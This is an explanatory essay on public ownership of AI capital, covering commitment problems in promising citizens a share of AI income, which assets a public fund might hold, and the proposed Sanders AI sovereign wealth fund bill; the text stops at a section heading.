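# Public ownership of AI capital: giving citizens a share of AI income that is hard to take back

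## Why a promise to share AI income may not be believed

Public ownership of AI capital means that a country's citizens, directly or through their state, own part of what earns money from artificial intelligence, such as shares in AI companies, or data centres and their chips. Its supporters want the public to receive some of the AI rents, meaning the income from AI and the capital it runs on, above what it took to create that capital. A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced on June 18, 2026 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*) would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund.

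A government can sincerely promise every citizen a yearly payment from AI income, but a later government, or the same one when money is short, can stop paying. Citizens who expect this will place little value on the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop them.

### How income could move from wages to capital

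The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, has been growing in the United States for some time. Workers' share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that workers' share was usually 60 to 65 percent after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of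 America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI is probably not the main cause of the gap between wages and profits so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told clients in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap largely predate the AI boom. AI might make the gap grow faster.

Whether AI lowers labour's share of income depends on how easily firms can replace people with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers labour's share if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1. With the paper's baseline numbers, 10 percent more AI capital would reduce labour's share from 53 percent of output to about 52.5 percent. Wages fall only if σ is above a second, higher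 threshold, so workers can earn more while their share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average American wages while reducing labour's share, and would widen inequality because a few people own most of the capital.

According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income need not collapse even if machines do nearly every task, since pay can hold up if AI makes the remaining human work productive enough or if capital builds up fast enough. Most income could therefore end up going to owners, but this is not certain. A promised share would matter most in that case, because many people would have little else to live on.

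### Promises made under threat

The standard model of why people may not believe a promise to share income comes from the history of voting. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them, when they could have offered some money and kept their power. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927.

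Their model has a ruling rich minority and a poor majority. Each year the rich set a tax rate, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone. The tax rate has a ceiling, because above a certain level people move their work into an informal sector that the state cannot reach. The poor can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds. The rich then lose everything, but part of the economy is destroyed. Revolt is feasible only in some years, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war, and each year has probability q of being one of them. In such a year, the rich can pay transfers or permanently give the poor the vote.

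In quiet years the rich have nothing to fear, so they pay the poor nothing. The poor know this. When the rich offer them money in a dangerous year, they therefore count only that money and what they can expect in later dangerous years, and ignore any promise of payments in quiet years.

In an invented example, 80 poor people earn $10,000 a year each and 20 rich people earn $60,000 each. The highest workable tax is 50 percent. Sharing the revenue equally among all 100 people would raise each poor person's income by $5,000, to $15,000. A revolt would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the 80 poor people, giving each $12,500 a year from then on. Everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so a steady yearly income is worth ten times its annual amount.

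| What a poor person can expect | Value today |
|---|---|
| No transfers, ever | $100,000 |
| Maximum transfers in dangerous years only, q = 0.2 | $114,000 |
| Revolt | $125,000 |
| Maximum transfers in dangerous years only, q = 0.6 | $132,000 |
| The vote, and so maximum transfers every year | $150,000 |

The second row shows the commitment problem. The poor get $5,000 now. After that, they have a one-in-five chance of getting $5,000 each year, which is worth an average of $1,000 a year, or $9,000 in present value. Together with their own earnings, these payments give them $114,000, but a revolt would give them $125,000. The rich cannot offer more because the tax is already at its ceiling, but they can give the poor the vote. The poor then set the tax themselves and have no reason to revolt, and each rich person keeps $40,000 a year, whereas a revolt would leave them with nothing.

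The rich would have lost less if they had been able to bind themselves to a promise. If the poor had believed in a transfer of slightly more than $2,500 a year, they would have preferred it to revolt, and each rich person would have kept nearly $50,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler version of the model, in which the elite never gives up power if the two sides can make binding deals.

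In the fourth row, danger returns in three years out of five, and temporary transfers are enough because the poor expect to be able to demand them again. In this example, temporary transfers become enough when q reaches four-ninths. A majority that can rarely threaten its rulers can't rely on their promises, so it has to take something permanent while it can. Acemoglu and Robinson use the credibility of promises under frequent threats to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise. If the poor can remember broken promises and punish them, the threshold for q is lower but does not disappear.

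Some historical evidence fits the model. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the first reform, told parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The later research in the Academy's review gives more mixed support. Haggard and Kaufman studied about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in more than half of them. Treisman, looking at cases since 1800, thought that only a third fitted the picture of an elite that democratises deliberately. The model therefore leaves out a lot as a general theory of democracy, but its account of why a promise fails requires only that the promiser's reasons for paying can lapse while it keeps the power to stop.

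The model's assumption that nobody can take the vote back is weaker, and it matters more for AI income. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 removed 2.8 million men from the rolls, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops the assumption and allows the elite to mount a coup when it loses too much under democracy. An arrangement meant to be permanent therefore lasts only if those who could undo it would lose a lot by doing so.

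Legal power is what the law lets a group do, and actual power is what the group can do through force, money, work or organisation. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but the landowning elite used intimidation, violence and control over jobs to keep much of the old economy in place. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) traces actual power largely to who has the resources to organise, sway legislators or threaten trouble. On that view, a public stake in AI could pay citizens an income and also give them some of the means to defend it, depending on who holds the stake and how.

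### Three ways to hand over a share

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which restates the argument, treats the welfare state, the vote and constitutional social rights as such commitments. Ownership of capital could be another, and most proposals for sharing AI or resource income use one of three devices.

The Sanders bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of financial assets that a state owns and invests for public purposes. Citizens own no individual share of such a fund and receive whatever the state decides to pay out, as cash or public services.

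Universal basic capital gives every citizen income-earning assets in their own name, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. The dividends go to the holder. Some versions restrict sales so that people cannot sell their stake in a bad year and end up with nothing.

Under direct distribution, or "oil-to-cash", the government pays resource income to citizens in equal amounts without passing it through the budget. One proposal would have done this with Nigeria's oil. The state or a company still owns the asset.

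*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals like these by how much control over capital they give citizens. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper takes to include full robotics.) The lowest is philanthropy, in which the owners of the machines give money away because they expect one another to. The next is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, under which citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens more control, since the state can also act as a shareholder and collects its dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital gives them more still, because they hold the votes and receive the dividends directly. The highest is basic capital with kill switches, under which each citizen owns some actual equipment and can shut it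 down, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and include it to show where the scale leads.

They do not classify direct distribution, but it seems to belong with basic income, since citizens receive cash. They also warn that control has more than one dimension. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares might give citizens more say over a company than they would have as millions of small shareholders.

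Trammell and Ho take seriously the view that giving citizens control may not be worth the trouble. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not stop. This is evidence for that view, though today's pensioners live among working taxpayers whose cooperation the state still needs. The scale ranks only how much control citizens have while an arrangement lasts, not how easily it can be ended. Even a shareholding with full voting rights can disappear if a parliament can quickly cancel it.

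### The comparison with oil

Rentier states, which live mainly on resource income such as oil, give some idea of what happens when a government needs little tax from its people. An ordinary government that builds schools gets some of the money back, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A government that lives on oil gets its revenue whether or not it builds them. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments and companies in the same position, where spending on people no longer pays for itself because revenue comes from machines.

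Oil states have varied more than this suggests, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had one autocrat in charge from the 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue, much as Acemoglu and Robinson do, that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison with oil but goes too far when it puts Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found oil, and its citizens have done very well.

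Resource money removes one reason for a government to look after its people, but the outcome also depends on whether other reasons remain. The comparison with oil understates the danger of AI, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells and ministries and to serve in the army. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace workers, officials and soldiers, which would weaken the other reasons too and might in time bring the threat of revolt close to zero.

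### What it would cost to take the share back

All of this suggests judging a promised share by what a ruler would lose by cancelling it. Call that loss C, the cost of taking back. Suppose the public's claim pays T dollars a year, and the ruler counts a dollar next year as worth d dollars today, with d below 1. Cancelling saves T this year, dT next year, d²T the year after, and so on. The whole series adds up to T/(1 − d), and the claim is safe while

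T/(1 − d) < C.

In the quiet years of the voting model C is zero, so no promise passes.

The Sanders bill supplies a realistic size for T. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion and suggests a 5 percent yearly dividend, which comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. With d at 0.95, a ruler who cancelled that dividend would gain $350 billion divided by 0.05, or $7 trillion. The cost of taking it back would have to be higher. (The sum equals the value of the fund only because the dividend rate and the discount happen to be the same 5 percent.)

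The gain depends heavily on d. A ruler who expects to lose office soon might value next year's dollar at 80 cents (d = 0.8) and would gain $1.75 trillion. A patient ruling group with d at 0.98 would gain $17.5 trillion. The secure, far-sighted regime is more tempted because it expects to be around to enjoy the savings.

If the dividend grows, the ruler must also stand to lose more from cancelling it. With growth of 3 percent a year, a ruler with d at 0.95 would gain about $16.3 trillion by cancelling. If the dividend grew by more than about 5.3 percent a year indefinitely, the discounted payments would have no finite sum, and no fixed loss could protect the claim. Supporters of public ownership hope for rapid growth in AI profits, so they need a loss that grows with the payment. One way to get this is to make the loss recur every year, so that the ruler compares the yearly loss with the yearly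 saving.

Several things could go into C:

- output that the economy loses if people strike, work less or stop building businesses
- the tax the government would have collected on that output
- unrest, which costs money to put down and may cost the ruler power
- officials and soldiers who refuse to carry out the order
- investors who conclude that their own property is next, and who then leave or charge more to lend
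- penalties from abroad, such as sanctions or the loss of assets that the state holds in other countries

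## Choosing which assets the public should own

The money that customers spend on AI passes through several kinds of company, and a public stake in one kind pays well only if the profits end up there. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes three groups, which often overlap. Hardware vendors sell chips and computers, cloud providers own data centres and rent out computing power (compute), and AI labs run models on that compute and sell the results. Landowners and power companies supply the sites and electricity, and businesses of every kind use AI, sometimes in robots, to produce ordinary goods and services.

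### Where the profits have gone so far

AI profits have already shifted once between parts of the industry. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that infrastructure companies captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, and that the labs started to capture it in 2026. In the first months of that year, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $44 billion. But the analysis goes too far in claiming that labs now capture all the value. In August, the chip maker Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of nearly $60 billion (Axios, *Nvidia almighty*, 2026), more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May.

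Investors have priced the labs' shares on the expectation that the companies will earn far more than they do now. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue that would justify these prices. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as free cash flow, the two need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent margin, they need $733 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash earned after year ten. OpenAI has reportedly projected that between 2026 and 2030 it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in. A public fund that held only OpenAI shares would probably have to sell some of them to pay citizens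 anything in those years.

Businesses that use AI may also keep some of the gains. With railways, most of the growth went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. But competition can force businesses to pass these gains on to customers. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), cheaper compute lowers the profits of firms that build on another company's AI model until compute costs fall to a certain level, after which further falls raise profits.

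### Why hardware could end up with most of the income

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect owners of hardware to win in the long run if AI becomes able to do all essential work. They describe the economy as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Y is output, and K is physical capital, including buildings, ordinary machines, chips and robots. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the work done by AI software. The function G combines H and AI into one cognitive input, S. Machines and instructions each require the other, so K and S are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

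What happens to incomes depends on how far AI can replace people within S:

- If AI remains a tool, human thinking stays scarce and essential. AI's share of income rises for a while and then falls towards zero, and physical capital and human work divide the rest.
- If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, people move into the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck and pay well. Output grows more than in the first case and AI's share may stay high for longer, but it also ends near zero.
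- If AI can do every essential task, people are no longer a bottleneck. Software can spread to all the available hardware almost at once, whereas chips and robots take time and materials to build. Hardware becomes the scarce input, and the share of physical capital tends towards one.

A simple version of their production function, Y = 2KS/(K + S), shows why the owner of the scarce input gets nearly all the income. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, capital's share is S/(K + S). The table keeps hardware fixed while AI software improves.

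| Hardware (K) | Cognitive input (S) | Output | Income of hardware owners | Income of software owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 1 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.62 (90%) | 0.18 (10%) |
| 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.96 (99%) | 0.02 (1%) |

Software becomes 99 times as plentiful and its owners lose 96 percent of their income.

This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and his co-authors assume that physical capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run. Under their formula, capital's share would then stay constant at some level below one. They also expect a transition in which software's share could rise sharply before the shortage of hardware brings it down. An investor who bought only data centres might therefore miss many years of software profits, even if the bet on hardware eventually proved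 right.

An asset can also earn a large share of income without earning a large rent. If anyone can build another data centre, competition will push the return down to what investors need to build it, and owners will earn a lot in total but little above their costs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) therefore makes the opposite assumption to Growiec and colleagues, that the lasting surplus belongs to whoever owns the trained models and the brands, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips. The paper assumes this about where the industry is heading rather than estimating it. Which view is right probably depends on whether good models are harder to copy than chips and power, and both were scarce in 2026.

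In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) also expect capital's share to approach one, but they don't separate software from hardware. They argue that extra capital has historically lost value quickly without more workers, much as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. The rich could not keep increasing their share of income just by accumulating capital, because this lowered returns and raised wages. Robots that can replace workers would remove this limit.

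They are more concerned with who owns the capital at that point. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate that it is well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or running robots. Most people would therefore enter an automated economy with no assets or with assets that automated production doesn't use.

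### Four possible holdings

The public could own shares in a few AI developers, shares in a broad index of companies, compute and data centres, or land and energy.

| Holding | AI rents it would catch | Risk | How income could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few AI developers | Profits from leading models and brands, while they last | Very high | Easily, to suppliers, business partners or new companies |
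| Compute and data centres | Much of the income if hardware stays scarce, but little rent if it is easy to build | High | New investment can go to other owners or countries |
| Broad index of companies | Some of the profit wherever it lands, mixed with much income unrelated to AI | Lowest | Mainly to private companies outside the index |
| Land and energy | Little now, perhaps much more later | Moderate, with a long wait | Land cannot move, but new power plants can go elsewhere |

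Shares in AI developers would give the public the most direct claim on AI, but also the greatest chance of losing most of its investment. In 2025 Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Peterson cites a report that the company has since taken on at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, about 80 percent of which it must pay regardless of demand. A developer might also earn its largest profits through partnerships, such as a jointly owned drug company, and the contracts would determine whether public shareholders benefit.

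Owning compute spreads the risk over more users, since companies other than the top labs use much of the world's supply, according to the research group Epoch AI. But compute doesn't keep its value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30 percent a year, which would leave $100 billion of chips worth about $17 billion after five years. The stock of AI compute also tripled in 2025, so a government that owned 10 percent at the start of the year and bought no more would have owned 3.3 percent by the end. A data centre is therefore more like a business that needs constant reinvestment than like an oil field, and a government could run down the public's claim just by not buying new chips.

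The holder of an index does not have to predict which layer of the AI supply chain will profit most, but the index needs to be broad. The Bank for International Settlements charts 20 large companies in the AI supply chain, with headquarters in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance as privately held. An index of listed American companies would leave out the foreign and private ones. It would also miss more of the American economy than it once did, because private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now, by Trammell and Patel's figures. A public fund is big enough to buy into private companies, which most citizens cannot do. However, holding a small stake in every company gives the fund less influence over any one of them.

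Land is appealing because it is the hardest asset to move. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, add other assets whose supply is more or less fixed, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. The drawback is that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of an increase. They expect the share to rise greatly if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the available land, but that could take a long time.

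A broad index that includes private and foreign companies seems the best core holding. Land is a reasonable addition for a country that already owns a lot of it. A large stake in a few AI developers is hard to justify unless the public gets the shares very cheaply.

### When profits move from developers to chip makers

In a hypothetical example, AI produces $200 billion of rents a year. Developers receive $100 billion, chip makers $60 billion, data-centre operators $20 billion and businesses that use AI $20 billion. If one public fund owns half of every developer and another owns a quarter of every company in all four groups, each fund is entitled to $50 billion a year.

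Chip makers then raise their prices and collect another $60 billion. Developers need the chips and cannot charge their own customers more, so their profits fall to $40 billion.

| Fund | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all developers | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| A quarter of all four groups | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The first fund loses 60 percent of its income even though AI is as profitable as before and nobody has repealed a law or evaded a tax. It therefore matters whether a law such as the Sanders bill defines chip makers as AI companies.

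Chip makers may well be able to do this. In May, Nishball and colleagues thought that Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures its chips, could raise prices substantially without losing demand, and they called TSMC's failure to do so a strategic error. Owners could also deliberately shift profits to companies the public doesn't own. Some investors in AI labs also sell them computing services, as Peterson points out, so they can earn money from both the sales and their shares. If the public owned half of a lab and none of its supplier, an investor in both would gain from a higher price for compute, because the public would bear half the cost. Spreading public ownership across many companies, including suppliers, removes most of this incentive.

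### Taxing the income instead

A government could avoid choosing assets by taxing capital income and dividing the revenue equally. In theory, this can produce the same incomes as public ownership. If capital income averages $50,000 a person, a 50 percent tax gives everyone $25,000. Someone with no capital ends up with $25,000, and someone with $1 million of capital income ends up with $525,000. Each would have the same income as under the tax if citizens instead owned half of all capital in equal shares and present owners kept the other half.

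Growiec and colleagues find that either route can reduce income inequality even under full automation, but they see some advantages in ownership. Citizens' dividends grow with capital automatically, whereas a cash payment keeps up only if the law ties it to capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against such a law. Ownership also makes wealth more equal, which an income tax does not do directly.

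How much a tax would discourage useful investment depends on what is taxed. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a proportional tax on profits does not change how much firms automate, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. The model does not include the possibility that people save less or invest elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish rents, which a government can tax without discouraging investment, from the normal return, which investors need to invest at all. They would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people do most of the consuming, and tax capital directly only if AI systems start using much of the output for their own purposes. In their simplest model of that later stage, the best tax rate on capital is about 4 percent a year.

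Capital can also leave a country that taxes it more heavily than others do. Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital in two countries and put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. According to Trammell and Patel, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade at a 5 percent return, and in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Profits can move even faster. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes how a British customer of OpenAI has a contract with an Irish or American company, so ordinary British corporate tax does not apply to the profit. A shareholder, however, has a claim on the profit wherever the company reports it.

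A token tax avoids some of this by charging for AI where people use it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers bill for. Under the proposal in *Position*, a 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of a final customer's bill, and cloud companies would check the token counts. Countries with no AI companies of their own could collect it. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks. That prediction seems too strong for a tax on the whole bill, since the bill also pays for chips and electricity. The exemption for business customers would limit the tax's revenue sooner.

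### How much the public would need to capture

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become to pay for a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. In the July 2026 version, the transfer is affordable when

b ≤ Θ(1 − c)R.

Here b is the transfer as a share of GDP, and R is capital's share of GDP, which rises as AI improves. Public capture, Θ, is the part of capital income that the public receives through taxes or ownership, and c is the part spent on running AI and complying with rules. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 percent, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate, and c at 60 percent, based on estimates of OpenAI's costs. The model also assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks, that no new tasks appear, and that machine and human tasks complement each other (an elasticity of 0.66).

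On these assumptions, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI. With other plausible running costs, the multiple ranges from 4.8 to 7.6. If public capture rose to 33 percent, 3.2 times would be enough.

The first figure cannot be right, however. Even if capital received all of GDP, capturing 14.5 percent of the 40 percent left after costs would give the public only 5.8 percent of GDP. The formula reaches 11 percent only if capital's share is about 190 percent of GDP. Even if costs were 30 percent, roughly what Anthropic's margin implies, the public could receive at most 10.2 percent of GDP, still short of the 11 percent needed. With 33 percent capture and the original costs, the limit is 13.2 percent, and the transfer becomes affordable once capital receives about 83 percent of GDP. The correction strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that public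 capture matters as much as AI's abilities, since at today's capture rate no improvement in AI would pay for the transfer.

If the present tax stayed in place and companies paid out their profits, the public could reach 33 percent by owning about 22 percent of all AI capital. A higher tax could raise the same amount, so the case for ownership over taxation depends largely on whether ownership would last longer.

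Income from shares that citizens hold in their own names may be harder to take back than a payment funded by taxes. A government must collect a tax every year from people who would prefer not to pay, and investors welcome a tax cut, so they may not object if the government ends the payment. Seizing citizens' shares, however, could frighten every other owner of property. If the state owns the shares itself, it can stop paying citizens more easily, because it can keep the dividends without seizing anything from a private owner.

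## Acquiring the shares

A government can acquire AI shares for its citizens by levying a tax payable in stock, accepting shares as gifts, buying them, or taking them in return for public support. It can also ask companies to pledge part of their future profits. The method affects how much the public gets and how many powerful people will later want to undo the arrangement. Owners who lost half their company to a tax have more reason to lobby to get the shares back than owners who sold at a fair price.

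### The tax in the Sanders bill

The Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax AI companies in their own shares instead of money. It would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from these activities:

- AI data centres
- chips, computers and other equipment for training or running AI
- AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve
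- robots that use AI to work at least partly without human control

The list includes chip makers, so the public would not lose out if profits moved from developers to Nvidia. It leaves out businesses that only use AI. Companies under common control count as one, which stops a large company from splitting itself into small ones to stay below the threshold. But a start-up worth $4 billion would have a strong reason to hold its AI sales at $199 million, because another $2 million of sales would take it over the threshold and cost its owners $2 billion.

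Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 percent of the total. If the founders have a class of shares with extra votes, the Treasury would get the same proportion of that class too. Nothing in a company's charter could prevent it from issuing these shares. The shares would go into a fund run by a commission, which would also vote them.

Many of the largest AI companies also sell other things. The bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. Afterwards, the AI company could not own, finance, share directors with or enter a joint venture with any other kind of business. This would stop a developer from earning its largest profits through partnerships in which the public has no stake.

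The separation would be much harder in practice than it looks on paper. Google's search engine runs partly on AI models, so it isn't obvious whether it belongs with the AI business or with the rest of the company. The separation clause also doesn't prohibit a parent company from signing a long contract before the split that obliges its AI business to supply it at low prices, which would leave much of the profit in private hands.

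The bill does more to stop companies from leaving the country. A company that moved its legal home abroad through a merger would generally still count as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company. It would also count if its managers stayed mainly in the United States, along with a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. A summary of the bill, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says that anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI goods and services would have to report the purchase to the tax authority, which would make it hard for a seller to hide.

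### Dilution in a company with 100 shares

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage of a company when it issues new shares to others. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and its founder owns 10 of them. To give the Treasury half the company, it has to issue 100 more. The founder still has 10 shares, but they are now 5 percent of the company, down from 10 percent. The company is still worth $1,000, so each share is now worth $5, and the founder's holding has fallen from $100 to $50.

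Dilution can later reduce the Treasury's percentage in the same way, because AI companies pay their staff partly in new shares. To counter this, the bill includes a further tax that would give the Treasury one new share for every share the company issues to anyone else.

| Stage | Treasury's shares | Private shares | Treasury's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 50% |
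| Staff receive 20 shares, no further tax | 100 | 120 | 45.5% |
| Staff receive 20 shares, with the further tax | 120 | 120 | 50% |

A company would owe more tax every time it issued shares, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time". The effect is largest when a company sells shares to raise money. If the company in the example, worth $1,000, raised another $100, it would be worth $1,100 and the Treasury would own $550 of it. The Treasury would have gained $50 without investing anything. The existing private owners would bear that cost, because new investors would offer a lower price for the new shares.

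In effect, the public would receive half of any money an AI company raised by selling shares. If OpenAI covered its projected $278 billion shortfall to 2030 entirely by selling shares, its private owners would lose another $139 billion to the public. They would probably prefer to borrow, but heavy borrowing would make the public's shares riskier because lenders get paid before shareholders.

That is a real drawback, but a stake without this protection is very easy to take back. The other owners could shrink it year after year without repealing any law, and most citizens would never notice.

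### What the fund could pay

The sponsor's yearly payout of $350 billion comes to about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans, but only if the government pays all of it out in cash. The bill would also let Congress spend the money on health care, education and housing.

The source of the cash is less clear. A company pays the same dividend on each share of a given class, so to pay the public $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all shareholders about $700 billion. Nvidia recently made a profit of nearly $60 billion a quarter, and paying out all of it for a year would cover only about a third of this total. Some AI developers still spend more than they earn. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but the bill does not allow any payout to require this. The first dividends could therefore be well below $1,000.

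The $7 trillion estimate uses current valuations, which the tax itself would probably lower. The commission would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety and environmental aims as well as financial ones, and investors might pay less for a company whose largest shareholder did not put profit first. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would not have paid for the shares, but its fund would still bear part of the losses. A 20 percent fall would take $1.4 trillion off the fund and $70 billion off the yearly payout.

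### What the companies have offered

OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake, which it would give voluntarily. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would pay dividends to every citizen, including people who own no investments. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Chief executive Sam Altman called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

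A more definite offer emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* valued the stake at more than $40 billion and described the talks as still "conceptual" after more than a year. OpenAI wanted other leading labs to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

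The table applies the Sanders bill's 5 percent payout to stakes of different sizes.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $102 |
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,020 |

Some investors in the labs thought the offer was mostly for show, and one with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That seems right, since the offer comes to $6 a person, though a similar gift from the whole industry would be worth having.

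Anthropic has written in favour of public ownership too. Axios describes a paper in which the company supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets in advance instead of taxing and redistributing the income later. People whose jobs are most exposed to AI would have priority. The Sanders bill also quotes an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI fund. This overstates what they proposed. The quoted passages contain no offer from either company to give up half its stock, and Musk proposed government cheques, not a fund.

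President Trump has been surprisingly receptive to government stakes in AI companies. In early June he said the government might take stakes in leading companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He said the public could "essentially become a partner" (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments. Trump had already ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

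Zuckerman was still discussing a possible AI fund in late August, and no deal seems to have followed by early December. Congress has not passed the Sanders bill. Even a voluntary deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios.

A gift is safer than a tax in one respect, because it leaves no former owner with a grievance. But the giver sets the terms. OpenAI's reported offer came while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. A 5 percent stake with no protection against dilution would also fall to 3.3 percent if the company increased its number of shares by half.

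### Buying shares or taking them in return for support

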